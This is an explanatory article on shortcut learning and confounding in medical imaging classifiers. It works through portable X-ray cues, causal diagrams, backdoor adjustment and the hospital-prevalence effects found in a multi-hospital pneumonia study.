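# Shortcut learning in medical imaging and clinical data: how confounders and backdoor paths mislead models

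## What are shortcuts, confounders and backdoor paths?

Shortcut learning occurs when a machine-learning model relies on a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data but is not what its developers want it to detect. In medicine, developers usually want the model to detect a clinical sign, such as a white patch on a lung, but the shortcut is often evidence of the care the patient received.

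Suppose a model looks for pneumonia, a lung infection, in chest X-rays. Patients who can walk or sit in a wheelchair have their X-rays taken on a fixed machine in the radiology department. For patients too ill to go there, a technician brings a portable machine to the bed, and the image may carry the word PORTABLE in a corner. Because these patients are more likely to have pneumonia, a model that raises its estimated probability of pneumonia whenever the word appears will beat chance without using any information from the lungs.

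Something like this seems to have happened in practice. *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?*, a blog post that accompanied a study of pneumonia models across hospitals, shows heatmaps of the image regions that raised or lowered a model's prediction. In one scan, the word PORTABLE and the markers that technicians place beside the patient raised the prediction, while the patch in the upper right lung that could have been pneumonia lowered it. The model still ranked that scan at the 88th percentile of risk. A few heatmaps are only suggestive, though. The dataset doesn't record which scans were portable, so nobody could measure how much the model relied on the cue.

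### Training and testing a classifier

An image classifier is a program that gives an image a score for each possible label. Developers train it on images that already have labels, often taken from radiologists' written reports. The program scores an image, a loss function measures how far the score is from the label, and an optimisation routine adjusts the program's parameters a little to reduce the loss. This repeats over many thousands of images. The network in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) had almost seven million parameters. Because nothing in the procedure restricts the program to features of the lungs, it can learn any pattern in the pixels that lowers the loss.

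Developers hold some data back to test whether a model works on new cases. Zech and colleagues put 70% of the patients at two hospital systems into a training set and 10% into a tuning set, which guides choices such as when to stop training. The remaining 20% formed a test set, which was kept from the model until the final measurement. They split the data by patient rather than by image, which matters because, as *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging* (2025) points out, a model can do well by memorising features of a person whose X-rays appear in both the training and test sets.

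Researchers usually report the result as an AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, with a tie counting as half. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Because the AUC depends only on how the model ranks patients, a good AUC does not guarantee that a score of 30% corresponds to a 30% risk.

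A hypothetical example illustrates how much a shortcut can raise a model's AUC. Suppose 1,000 hospital patients have a chest X-ray and 100 of them have pneumonia. Portable scans were used for 74 of the 100 patients with pneumonia and 186 of the other 900. A model that reads only the word PORTABLE scores portable scans higher than the rest. There are 100 × 900 = 90,000 pairs of one patient with pneumonia and one without. The model ranks 74 × 714 = 52,836 of these pairs correctly and ties on 32,328. Each tie counts as half, so the AUC is (52,836 + 16,164) / 90,000, or about 0.77.

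An internal test uses unseen cases from the same sources as the training data. At the invented hospital, the model's AUC would be about 0.77 again on next year's patients, since staff still use the portable machine for the same sort of patient. An external test uses cases from a source that supplied no training data. If a second hospital took every X-ray at the bedside with a portable machine, the model would give every patient the same score, so every pair would be a tie and the AUC would be 0.5.

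A model overfits when it fits accidents of the training cases that do not recur, such as the noise in particular images. Its score then drops on new patients, including those from the same hospital, and the developers notice. A shortcut is different because it is a real regularity of the place where the data came from, so it recurs in the held-out cases and raises the internal test score. Zech and colleagues guarded against overfitting in the standard way, by stopping training when performance on the tuning set no longer improved, and all their results came from held-out images. In three of five comparisons, the models still did worse at an outside hospital than at the hospitals that supplied their training data.

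External tests don't reliably expose shortcuts either. Clinicians order portable X-rays for much the same reason everywhere, so a model that recognises them may also perform fairly well at a new hospital, as the blog post notes. An external score can also drop for reasons unrelated to shortcuts. Zech and colleagues mention differences in which patients enter the dataset and how each site assigns labels. A test exposes a shortcut when the circumstance that linked the shortcut to the disease has changed, which may or may not be the case at a new hospital.

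### The definition, and a horse

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual definition of shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but "fail to transfer to more challenging testing conditions". Under this definition, the shortcut is the rule and the feature behind it is a "shortcut feature", though many people call the feature itself the shortcut.

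They place such rules in a taxonomy of four nested levels. The widest level contains every possible rule, most of them useless. The second contains the rules that solve the training data, including those that overfit. The third contains the rules that also solve a test set drawn from the same distribution, including shortcuts. The fourth contains the intended solution, the only rule that still works when the test data differ systematically from the training data.

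Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but no better than guessing when the shapes moved, because it had learned their position. A rule based on shape, or one based on counting white pixels (the moons were smaller), would have passed the first test equally well, so testing on similar pictures could not have distinguished the three rules. Nothing in the training pictures marks shape as the right answer either. The people who set the task decide that, and Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder".

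An older name for shortcut learning is the Clever Hans effect, after a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that appeared to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with a hoof. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, a mathematics teacher and amateur horse trainer, sincerely believed Hans could calculate.

The psychologist Oskar Pfungst worked out the trick. In *Clever Hans*, he reports that the horse got 90 to 100% of the answers right when the questioner knew the answer, and at most 10% when the questioner did not. Pfungst then fitted the horse with large blinders. Hans was right in 89% of the 56 tests in which he could see the questioner and in 6% of the 35 in which he could not. He was responding to a slight upward jerk of the head, which questioners made unintentionally when his taps reached the right number.

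Earlier observers had also covered Hans's eye and concluded that he needed no visual cue, but their coverings were too small or too loose. When Pfungst tried small blinders, he could not tell in 39 of 108 tests whether Hans had looked past the edge, and Hans answered 72% of those tests correctly. If a test only partly removes a cue, a subject that relies on the cue can still appear competent.

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues applied the horse's name to machine-learning models in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019). *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) equates Clever Hans behaviour with reliance on a shortcut. The name is also common in medical imaging. Vásquez-Venegas, Wu and colleagues reviewed that field in *Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging* (2024) and found that most machine-learning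 studies neither report nor test for the problem.

### Chain, common cause, collider

Researchers draw causal diagrams to explain why a scanner can predict a disease. The arrows in these diagrams run from causes to effects, and following them never leads back to the starting point. Every such diagram is made up of three small patterns. It is important to know how each pattern behaves when researchers condition on its middle variable, which means comparing only cases that have the same value of that variable.

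In a chain, one variable causes a second, which causes a third, as in pneumonia → breathlessness → portable scan. Association flows along the chain, so portable scans predict pneumonia. Conditioning on the middle variable stops the flow. Among equally breathless patients, the type of scan does not help predict pneumonia, provided breathlessness is the only link between them.

A common cause has arrows to both of the other variables, as in portable scan ← frailty → pneumonia. The outer variables are associated here too, although neither affects the other. The invented hospital has this structure. Of its 1,000 patients, 200 are frail, and 40% of the frail have pneumonia, compared with 2.5% of the rest. Staff use the portable machine for 90% of frail patients and 10% of the others, whether or not they have pneumonia. These figures give the earlier counts, with pneumonia in 28% of portable scans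 (74 of 260) and 3.5% of fixed ones (26 of 740). Conditioning on frailty removes the association, because the pneumonia rate is 40% among frail patients and 2.5% among the others, whichever machine is used.

A collider, which is a variable caused by two others, behaves in the opposite way. In pneumonia → chest X-ray ← broken rib, the X-ray is a collider. It passes no association between pneumonia and broken ribs unless we condition on it. Suppose that out of 1,000 people, 100 have pneumonia and 100 have a broken rib, independently, so that 10 have both. Everyone with either condition has a chest X-ray, and so does one in ten of the remaining 810. Among those with an X-ray, pneumonia affects 10% of the people with a broken rib and 53% of the people without one (90 of 171). A model trained on these images will learn that a broken rib is strong evidence against pneumonia, although the two are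 independent in the population. This can happen without anyone choosing to condition on the X-ray, because the archive only contains images of people who had one.

### Confounders and the backdoor criterion

A confounder is a common cause of two variables, which makes them associated even if neither causes the other. *No Fair Lunch* (2023), a paper on dataset bias in medical imaging, introduces causal diagrams using an example with age, smoking, bladder cancer and deafness. Deafness predicts bladder cancer because both become more common with age, but treating deafness would not prevent the cancer.

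Confounding can also make a genuine sign of disease misleading. Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain, but so does normal ageing, and age also raises the risk of Alzheimer's. In *Causal machine learning for healthcare and precision medicine*, Sanchez, Voisey and colleagues (2022) trained a network to diagnose the disease from brain scans without accounting for age. It did worse on healthy people between 80 and 90, whose brains show changes similar to those caused by Alzheimer's.

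The diagram for this case contains two routes from the disease to the shape of the brain. One is the direct arrow, the disease's own effect. The other is Alzheimer's ← age → brain shape, and it is a backdoor path: a path between two variables that starts with an arrow into the first. An open backdoor path carries association that is not the first variable's effect on the second. (The word has nothing to do with backdoor attacks, in which someone maliciously plants a hidden trigger in a model.)

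In 1993 the computer scientist Judea Pearl gave a rule for separating the two, called the backdoor criterion. Under this rule, researchers find the effect of X on Y by adjusting for a set of variables, Z, that blocks every backdoor path from X to Y and includes nothing X causes, directly or indirectly. Z blocks a path if it contains the middle variable of a chain on that path, or a common cause on it. Z also blocks a path that has a collider, if Z contains neither the collider nor anything the collider causes. Adjusting for every recorded variable is a bad habit because one of them may be a collider.

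With a suitable Z, the effect follows from ordinary data:

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, Z = z) × P(Z = z), summed over the values z.

The expression do(X) means setting X by intervention rather than observing it. At the invented hospital, let X be the type of scan, Y pneumonia and Z frailty. If staff gave everyone a portable scan, the pneumonia rate would be 0.40 × 0.2 + 0.025 × 0.8 = 10%. If they gave everyone a fixed scan, the rate would be the same. The observed gap between 28% and 3.5% was therefore due entirely to the backdoor path through frailty.

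A diagnostic classifier predicts rather than estimates effects, so association from any open path lowers its loss. The diagram shows what would have to change for a given association to fail. The link through frailty lasts only while staff choose machines by frailty, whereas an infected lung looks infected on either machine. Some shortcuts do not involve a backdoor path. In the chain above, the pneumonia itself led staff to use the portable machine, and adjusting for common causes would leave that path open.

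### Why clinical data are prone to this

Ordinary photographs have shortcuts too. Geirhos and colleagues describe networks that recognise cows on grass but fail to recognise them on a beach. The grass doesn't depend on anyone's guess about the animal, but in a hospital, people who already suspect a diagnosis decide who is examined, on which machine and how urgently. Their suspicion rests on the history, the physical examination and earlier tests. Much of that information never enters the image, but some of it does through the choice of machine, which affects how the image looks.

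The portable X-ray is a clear example. *Sensitivity and Specificity Evaluation of Deep Learning Models for Detection of Pneumoperitoneum* (2020), a study of free air in the abdomen, says that staff use portable X-rays in the emergency room, in intensive care and on the wards, often for patients who cannot travel. It also notes that the image quality can be poorer, so the image may reveal that the scanner was portable even without a printed label. Most of the X-rays that Zech and colleagues had from Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, were portable scans of inpatients, while all those from Indiana were of outpatients. Clinicians order a portable scan to check a suspicion, so a model that bases its score on the type of scan repeats their suspicion as if it were a finding.

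The same influence can also affect the labels. The blog post notes that images from a particular scanner might go to a radiologist who suspects pneumonia more readily than colleagues do. The scanner would then predict the label even if it had no connection with the disease.

More data of the same kind will not help much, because a larger archive records the same habits more often, a point Geirhos and colleagues make about large datasets in general. The difficulty of the medical task probably matters too. In the blog post's early exploration, the model seemed to rely on regions outside the relevant organ more for pneumonia than for an enlarged heart, which is easier to spot. Zech and colleagues note that developers often shrink X-rays to 224 × 224 pixels to suit networks built for photographs, which discards fine detail in the lungs. Zech and colleagues expect this to increase reliance on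 confounders.

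## By which causal routes does clinical practice enter a prediction?

The use of a portable X-ray machine can predict pneumonia because of a patient's frailty, breathlessness, or a radiologist who is quick to suspect the disease. A classifier will use this association whatever its cause, but the cause determines what has to stay the same at another hospital for the association to hold there.

### Splitting the image in two

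*A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases for Fair and Robust Image Analysis* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) sorts these origins with a small causal diagram. Z is the patient's actual condition, which nobody observes directly, and Y is the dataset's label for that condition, which may be wrong. The image X has two parts. X_Z contains whatever the disease produces, such as a white patch in the lung, and X_A contains whatever reveals an attribute A of the patient or the examination. Jones and Glocker write mainly about attributes such as sex and race because their subject is fairness. But the scheme comes from *No Fair Lunch*, which also allows X_A to include artefacts of a hospital's equipment, so A can also be the scanner.

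In the simplest version of the diagram, the only arrows are A → X_A, Z → X_Z and Z → Y. Nothing connects the scanner to the disease, and the data satisfy a no-bias condition:

P(Y | X_Z, X_A) = P(Y | X_Z)

The label Y is independent of X_A given X_Z. Among images with the same signs of disease, a given label has the same probability on every scanner, so information about the scanner does not help a model predict the label.

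The condition can fail when an open path connects A to the other half of the diagram. Jones and Glocker call the result a prevalence disparity if the path connects to the disease, a presentation disparity if it connects to the disease's appearance in the image, and an annotation disparity if it connects to the label.

### Prevalence, presentation and annotation

In a prevalence disparity, the disease is more common in one group than in another. The path is X_A ← A → Z → Y, or a similar path through a common cause of A and Z, such as frailty. Conditioning on X_Z does not close the path, because X_Z is imperfect evidence of Z. The scanner would add no information if the lungs in the image settled the diagnosis, but it becomes more useful for prediction as the image gets harder to read.

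*Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) describes a hypothetical research team that trains a prostate cancer model on scans from a high-resolution MRI machine, mostly of younger men. The team then wants to use the model in ordinary clinics, which have weaker machines and a different mix of ages. Because machine type and patient age vary together, a model could learn to predict cancer risk from image quality.

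Whether a difference in disease prevalence between groups holds at another hospital depends on what caused it. Alzheimer's disease is more common in older people everywhere, so the association should persist for a model that reads age from a brain scan. *No Fair Lunch* contrasts this with a model that predicts biopsy results from photographs of skin. If people of different races have unequal access to dermatologists, the disease rates in the dataset will partly reflect who was able to see one, and the rates will change if access changes. A model that has learned the old rates will then overestimate risk in the group that used to have the high rate and underestimate it in the group that used to have the low one. It is most likely to misclassify healthy people in the first group and sick people in the second.

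In a presentation disparity, the disease looks different in different groups, and the path is X_A ← A → X_Z ← Z → Y. X_Z is a collider on this path, so X_A alone may not help predict the label. But a model also uses X_Z, which amounts to conditioning on the collider and makes X_A informative.

*No Fair Lunch* gives an example from ultrasound, where doctors in different regions refer patients for a scan at different stages of a disease. In a region that refers early, a faint shadow may well be the disease, because the disease still looks faint when most patients are scanned. In a region that refers late, the disease has usually grown by the time of the scan, so a faint shadow is more likely to be harmless. A model can recognise each region by the traces its scanners leave in the images and learn a separate rule for it. These rules fail when referral practice changes. If the late region starts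 referring early, the model will tend to dismiss faint shadows in patients who have the disease.

Other presentation disparities are biological and should hold elsewhere. For example, breast cancer looks different in men and women because their breast tissue differs in density. When the appearance of a disease changes between hospitals, Castro and colleagues think correction is impossible without strong assumptions about how it changed.

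In an annotation disparity, the attribute affects the label directly, along the path X_A ← A → Y. Suppose a language model extracts diagnoses from radiology reports and makes more mistakes in Spanish than in English, so patients at Spanish-speaking hospitals get less accurate labels. An image classifier that recognises those hospitals by their scanners can learn to reproduce the mistakes, which harms the patients whose disease the labels missed.

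If a model learns an association that comes from mistakes in the labels, an internal test will not expose it, because the test labels contain the same mistakes. The association disappears at a hospital with accurate labels. An association can also come from defensible clinical practice. For example, doctors may take age into account when they diagnose osteoporosis, so two people with similar scans can receive different diagnoses. A model that follows this practice works at any hospital with the same diagnostic criteria.

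### Treatment as a route

In these diagrams, the attribute affects the disease, its appearance or its label. In a hospital, the disease also affects the attribute, because people respond to the disease. A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and is visible on the next X-ray. The diagram is pneumothorax → chest drain → image.

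The path pneumothorax → drain → X_A starts with an arrow out of the disease, so, like the chain from pneumonia to the portable scan, it is not a backdoor path. It still breaks the no-bias condition because X_A ← drain ← pneumothorax → label is also open. In a table of counts, it would look exactly like a prevalence disparity.

The association between chest drains and pneumothorax should hold at other hospitals, because doctors there also drain pneumothoraces, so even an external test may not reveal that a model relies on it. Such a model fails patients whose pneumothorax nobody has noticed yet, because they have no drain. These are also the patients for whom an automatic reader would be most useful. The model may also raise false alarms for patients whose lung has recovered but whose drain is still in place.

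The causal arrow can also run from a medical device to a disease. For *Scaling Generative Foundation Models for Chest Radiography with Rectified Flow Transformers* (2026), three pulmonologists reviewed a causal diagram of chest X-ray findings until they agreed on every arrow. They kept arrows in both directions between pneumothorax and support devices, a category that includes drains and catheters. A pneumothorax can lead to a drain, but placing a catheter in a large central vein can puncture the lung and cause a pneumothorax. The catheter then affects both the disease and the image, which creates the backdoor path pneumothorax ← catheter → image. A causal diagram can't contain a loop, so the paper tells users to pick one direction according to their question. They can't determine which direction applies to a given patient from a label that only records "support device".

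Like the use of a drain, the choice of X-ray view can depend on the patient's disease. In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) draw an arrow from pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lung, to the direction of the X-ray beam. They reason that patients with a severe effusion move less easily, so staff more often image them lying down, with the beam passing from front to back. This assumption is plausible, but they did not measure it.

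### Selection as a route

The way people assemble a dataset can also create an association. *Causally motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels* (2021) describes an experiment that used chest X-rays from the public CheXpert archive but left out many women without pneumonia. In the resulting training set, 90% of the women had pneumonia and 90% of the men did not. Inclusion in the set is a collider (sex → inclusion ← pneumonia), and training on the set conditions on it.

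Castro and colleagues list ordinary practices that also select patients, including hospital admission, recruitment criteria and quality control. Some of these are more harmful than others. Suppose doctors decide whom to biopsy only by how a skin lesion looks in the image. The dataset will then contain too many suspicious lesions, but among lesions that look alike, the biopsied ones are no more likely to be cancer than the rest. The probability of cancer given the image, P(Y | X), is therefore the same inside and outside the dataset. It differs if doctors also act on information that the image lacks, such as a family history of cancer.

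*Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline, 2021) simulates a harmful case in which a model estimates the volume of a tumour from a scan taken after an injection of contrast agent, which brightens the image. The image value is the sum of tumour volume, dose of contrast agent and noise. The relation between image and volume stays the same if researchers discard scans because of the image itself, but changes if they mostly discard patients who received a low dose. A model trained on the remaining patients learns to attribute much of the brightness to the contrast agent, so it underestimates the tumour volume of patients who received low doses.

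An association due to selection may not hold even at the hospital that supplied the data. The hospital will run the model on everyone who has a scan, including the kinds of patient the selection removed, and the model is especially likely to be wrong about them.

### Recognisable and informative

All these routes make an attribute informative about the label, but a model can only exploit an attribute that it can recognise in the image. Jones and Glocker separate the two requirements with the law of total probability:

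p(y | x) = Σ p(y | x, a) × p(a | x), summed over the values a.

The term p(a | x) is the probability that the image comes from group a. If the image contains no information about the group, this probability is the group's share of the dataset, and the model averages over the groups with the same weights for every image. The term p(y | x, a) is the probability of the label for this image in group a. If it is the same in every group, the weights don't affect the prediction. A shortcut therefore requires groups that the model can tell apart and that have different label probabilities for the same image.

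Jones and Glocker measured how recognisable patient groups are by training classifiers to predict the group instead of the disease. Across 11 combinations of dataset and attribute, the mean AUC ranged from 0.64 for sex in retinal photographs to 0.99 for sex in chest X-rays. For chest X-rays, it was at least 0.92 for every attribute they tested (age, sex and race). They did not include the scanner as an attribute, but their results show that classifiers can learn much more than disease from a chest X-ray.

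They then tested whether the effect of an annotation disparity depends on how easily a model can recognise the groups. In each training set, they changed the labels of a random 25% of the diseased patients in one group to healthy. They trained ten models on the altered labels and ten on the originals, and tested all of them on correct labels. Where the AUC for recognising the group was below 0.9, the altered labels caused no statistically significant loss of accuracy, because the models could not separate the groups well and the mislabelled group benefited from the other group's correct labels. As groups became easier to recognise, accuracy fell further for the mislabelled group, while the other group was mostly unaffected.

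### Two scanners

In an invented example, a hospital has 2,000 chest X-rays, half from a portable scanner and half from a fixed one. Pneumonia is present in 40% of the images from the portable scanner and 4% of those from the fixed one.

| | Pneumonia | No pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Portable | 400 | 600 |
| Fixed | 40 | 960 |

Suppose a model always recognises the scanner but detects nothing in the lungs. The formula then gives each portable image a score of 40% and each fixed one 4%, which amounts to the rule "portable means pneumonia". The rule correctly identifies 400 of the 440 patients with pneumonia, a sensitivity of 91%, and 960 of the 1,560 without it, a specificity of 62%.

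Of the 686,400 pairs of one patient with pneumonia and one without, the model ranks 384,000 correctly and ties on 278,400, so its AUC is about 0.76.

However, all patients scanned on the same scanner get the same score, so the AUC within each group is 0.5. The model doesn't help a doctor at the bedside, who already knows the scanner is portable. It misses 40 patients, all from the fixed scanner, and raises 600 false alarms, all from the portable one.

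A model that can detect signs of pneumonia in the lungs may still use the scanner type in its prediction. Suppose a white patch appears in 80% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of the others, whichever machine they use. Among portable scans with a patch, 320 of 380 patients have pneumonia, or 84%. Among fixed scans with a patch, 32 of 128 do, or 25%. A model that gives these two scores for the same patch is correct at this hospital. At a second hospital, where 22% of patients have pneumonia whichever machine they use, the correct score for a patch is 69% on both. The model's scores there would be too high for portable scans with a patch and too low for fixed ones.

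The table could have resulted from frailty, breathlessness, the radiologist's habits or selection, and we can't tell which from the table alone. To see how selection could produce it, suppose the hospital took 10,000 portable X-rays and 4% of those patients had pneumonia, the same rate as with the fixed scanner. Whoever built the archive kept all 400 portable scans with pneumonia but only one in sixteen of the other 9,600. The archive then has 400 portable scans with pneumonia and 600 without, as in the table. If the hospital uses this model on all its patients, the model's score of 40% for portable scans will be ten times too high.

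*No Fair Lunch* argues that opposing causal diagrams can fit any training set equally well and can call for opposite remedies. Choosing a remedy therefore requires finding out how the patients, images and labels got into the dataset.

### Does the image cause the label?

The data also don't show whether the image causes the label or the label causes the image. Castro and colleagues call a task causal if the model predicts an effect (the label) from its cause (the image), and anticausal if it predicts the condition that produced the image.

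One test of whether an image causes its label is to imagine editing the image before anyone assigns the label. If the edit could change the label, the image causes it. Retouching a photograph of a skin lesion would not change the biopsy result, so predicting that result from the photograph is anticausal. Retouching could change whether a dermatologist looking at the photograph calls the lesion benign, suspicious or malignant, so predicting the dermatologist's answer is causal. Predicting the outline that a doctor draws around a tumour on a scan is also causal.

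Tasks whose labels come from radiology reports are harder to classify as causal or anticausal. The radiologist looks at the image, which suggests a causal task, but may also know the results of blood tests and other examinations. Castro and colleagues accept that there may be no single correct answer and ask researchers to state which causal diagram they assume.

The causal direction affects what stays stable when the patients change. In an anticausal task, pneumonia can become more common without changing how an infected lung looks, so P(X | Y) stays the same but P(Y | X), which the classifier estimates, changes. This is why the right score for a patch in the two-scanner example depended on the hospital. In a causal task, a radiologist may label images the same way when the patients change, so P(Y | X) can stay the same. It changes if the hospital adopts different labeling criteria or hires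 different readers. But a model that predicts a radiologist's labels well may only be copying the radiologist, including any habits unrelated to the disease.

### What backdoor adjustment can mean for an image

Many papers offer the backdoor formula as a way to stop a classifier from using shortcuts. With an image x and a confounder c, it reads:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, c) × P(c), summed over the values c.

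*Causal Reasoning Meets Visual Representation Learning* (2022) compares the adjusted probability with the ordinary conditional probability, P(y | x) = Σ P(y | x, c) × P(c | x), which is Jones and Glocker's formula with c in place of a. The adjusted version replaces P(c | x) with P(c), so it ignores any information about the confounder in the image. This seems like the right correction if c is the scanner.

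The difficulty is that do(x), applied to an image, means overwriting its pixels. *A Review of Causality for Learning Algorithms in Medical Image Analysis* (Vlontzos, Rueckert and Kainz, 2022) defines the do-operator as deleting the arrows into X and setting X to a chosen value. *Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction* (2022) treats pneumonia and the patient's sex as causes of the chest X-ray. In a diagram like that, overwriting the X-ray, for example by painting a white patch on it, has no effect on the patient. If y is the disease, P(y | do(x)) therefore equals P(y), whatever the image looks like.

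The formula does not give that answer, because its conditions don't hold. The path from image to disease, image ← disease, starts with an arrow into the image and has no variable in the middle to condition on, so no choice of c can block it. In the two-scanner example, adjusting the probability of pneumonia given a patch for the scanner gives 0.5 × 84% + 0.5 × 25%, or about 55%. This differs from the true probability after painting in a patch, which stays at 22%, the share of all patients who have pneumonia. It also differs from the 69% probability that a patient with a patch has pneumonia at a hospital where the scanner is uninformative.

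The formula makes more sense if y is something the image actually causes, such as a classifier's output. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) use it this way in *Chest X-ray Image Classification*. In their diagram, the image gives rise to causal and confounding features, and both affect the prediction. They train a network to separate the two and to predict the same label when confounding features from other images are added at random. Because they can't observe the real confounders, they assume a uniform distribution over the ones the network extracts.

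Nie and colleagues report a mean AUC of 0.857 over 14 findings, against 0.850 for the best earlier method they list. They measured this on the official split of a single archive. Shortcuts raise scores on test data from the same source as the training data, so a slightly higher score is weak evidence that the method removed them. The formula also can't show whether the network's "confounding" features correspond to letters and medical devices.

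Recent papers still differ in what y stands for. *Learning to Trim* (2026) studies systems that answer questions about medical images. Its y is the answer, which does depend on the image, so intervening on the image is meaningful. Like the method of Nie and colleagues, it has to approximate an unobserved confounder. *Unsupervised Causal Prototypical Networks for De-biased Interpretable Dermoscopy Diagnosis* (2026) draws diagnosis ← artefacts → image for skin photographs and attributes the path to selection. Taken literally, the diagram makes an artefact in the photograph a cause of the diagnosis. If selection is responsible, a more natural diagram has arrows from the artefact and the disease into inclusion in the dataset, which makes inclusion a collider and requires a different correction.

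Another option is to change the scanner or view without changing the disease. Xing and colleagues trained ten models to detect effusion, varying the strength of an artificial correlation between effusion and view in each model's training data. They then generated a version of each test image in the other view. The prediction changed for 11% of images when the model was trained with no added correlation and for 47% with the strongest correlation, while the AUC on real images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84 across the ten models. The effect being measured is well defined because y is the model's prediction and the intervention is on the view. However, the result depends on the quality of the generated images. In a separate check of such edits, a classifier recovered the original effusion status only about 73% of the time, so changing the view may sometimes have changed the apparent effusion.

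Researchers also use "adjusting" to mean something cruder, subtracting from each feature the part that a confounder predicts. Dockès and colleagues subtracted the effect of age in simulated data where age affected both the features and the risk of disease, and this removed most of the difference between patients and healthy people. They also trained models to predict who smoked, using 90,000 participants in the UK Biobank, a large health study, and tested them on 9,000 others, sometimes of different ages. Subtracting the effect of age made the predictions worse in every combination they tried.

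Castro and colleagues recommend adjusting for age in a study with several hospitals by giving the model the patient's age as an input alongside the image. The model can then account for one hospital having older patients than another, and nobody has to remove the traces of age from the scan.

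## How far can a model get by recognising the hospital?

A model can use the hospital as a shortcut if the image reveals where it was taken and the disease is more common at one hospital than at another. Zech and colleagues examined both conditions in their 2018 study of pneumonia. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, 42,396 from Mount Sinai and 3,807 from Indiana University's network. Of the Mount Sinai X-rays, 34.2% were labelled as showing pneumonia, compared with 1.2% from the NIH and 1.0% from Indiana.

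They trained one model on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both. These are the AUCs on held-out X-rays:

| Training data | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | Pooled test (both) | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The pooled model has an advantage when the test mixes patients from the two hospitals, and its internal score of 0.931 came from such a test. On patients from Mount Sinai alone, it did no better than the model trained only there (0.805 against 0.802), and on NIH patients it did slightly worse than the NIH model. It seems to have learned little about pneumonia from the second hospital's images.

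In Indiana, the pooled model scored 0.815, significantly below its internal score of 0.931. It still had the highest score of the three models there, although their margins of error overlap. The drop therefore has more to do with an inflated internal score than with a model that generalised unusually poorly. Zech and colleagues set the model's threshold to catch at least 95% of pneumonia cases in each test. The model then raised false alarms for 29% of patients without pneumonia in the pooled test and 77% in Indiana.

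### Ranking patients by hospital alone

Zech and colleagues compared their model with a trivial one that ignores the image. The trivial model gives every Mount Sinai patient the same score and every NIH patient a lower one, based on how common pneumonia is at each hospital. Its AUC on the pooled test was 0.861.

The prevalences and the sizes of the test sets almost reproduce this figure. The pooled test had 8,388 X-rays from Mount Sinai and 22,062 from the NIH. At 34.2% and 1.2%, that makes about 2,869 X-rays with pneumonia and 5,519 without at Mount Sinai, and 265 with and 21,797 without at the NIH. There are 3,134 × 27,316, or about 85.6 million, pairs of one X-ray with pneumonia and one without. They fall into three groups:

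- In 2,869 × 21,797 = 62.5 million pairs, the case with pneumonia is from Mount Sinai and the other is from the NIH. The trivial model ranks all of these correctly.
- In (2,869 × 5,519) + (265 × 21,797) = 21.6 million pairs, both X-rays are from the same hospital, so they tie.
- In 265 × 5,519 = 1.5 million pairs, the case with pneumonia is from the NIH and the other is from Mount Sinai. The trivial model gets all of these wrong.

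With ties counted as half, the AUC is (62.5 + 10.8) / 85.6, or about 0.857. The paper's accuracy figures imply that about 36% of the Mount Sinai test images showed pneumonia. That is slightly more than in the full dataset, which explains the small difference from 0.861.

The same breakdown helps to explain the pooled model's 0.931. About three-quarters of the pairs have one X-ray from each hospital. Given its scores within each hospital, the model must have ranked about 98% of these mixed pairs correctly to reach 0.931 overall. A learned shortcut need not account for all of this. By the same arithmetic, the model trained only at Mount Sinai ranked about 89% of the mixed pairs correctly and the NIH model about 79%, although neither could learn from its training data that the hospitals differ. Perhaps patients at Mount Sinai were sicker and their X-rays looked worse.

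### Changing only the prevalence gap

To isolate the effect of prevalence, Zech and colleagues drew five cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Every cohort had an overall prevalence of 5%, with equal rates in men and women, and only the split of cases between the hospitals changed. They trained a model on each cohort and tested it on held-out patients from the same cohort and on patients from Indiana. The second column below, which is not from the paper, gives the AUC a model would get in each cohort by ranking patients by hospital alone, calculated from the cohort's design.

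| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai / NIH | Hospital alone | Internal AUC | Indiana AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The internal score rose as the difference in pneumonia rates between the hospitals grew, whichever hospital had the higher rate. In Indiana, the score was lower for every unequal cohort than for the balanced one. A developer who chose between these models by internal score would pick the one that did worst in Indiana.

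If a model added the same amount to every Indiana patient's predicted risk because of their hospital, their ranking and the AUC would stay the same. The decline in the Indiana AUCs therefore suggests that the models trained on unequal cohorts learned less about lungs, or that they treated some Indiana images as more like Mount Sinai's than others. The evidence for a decline is fairly weak, because the Indiana data contain only 39 X-rays with pneumonia. The 95% confidence intervals for the lowest score (0.55 to 0.73) and the balanced model (0.65 to 0.82) overlap. The difference between internal and external scores is much clearer and was statistically significant for all four unequal cohorts.

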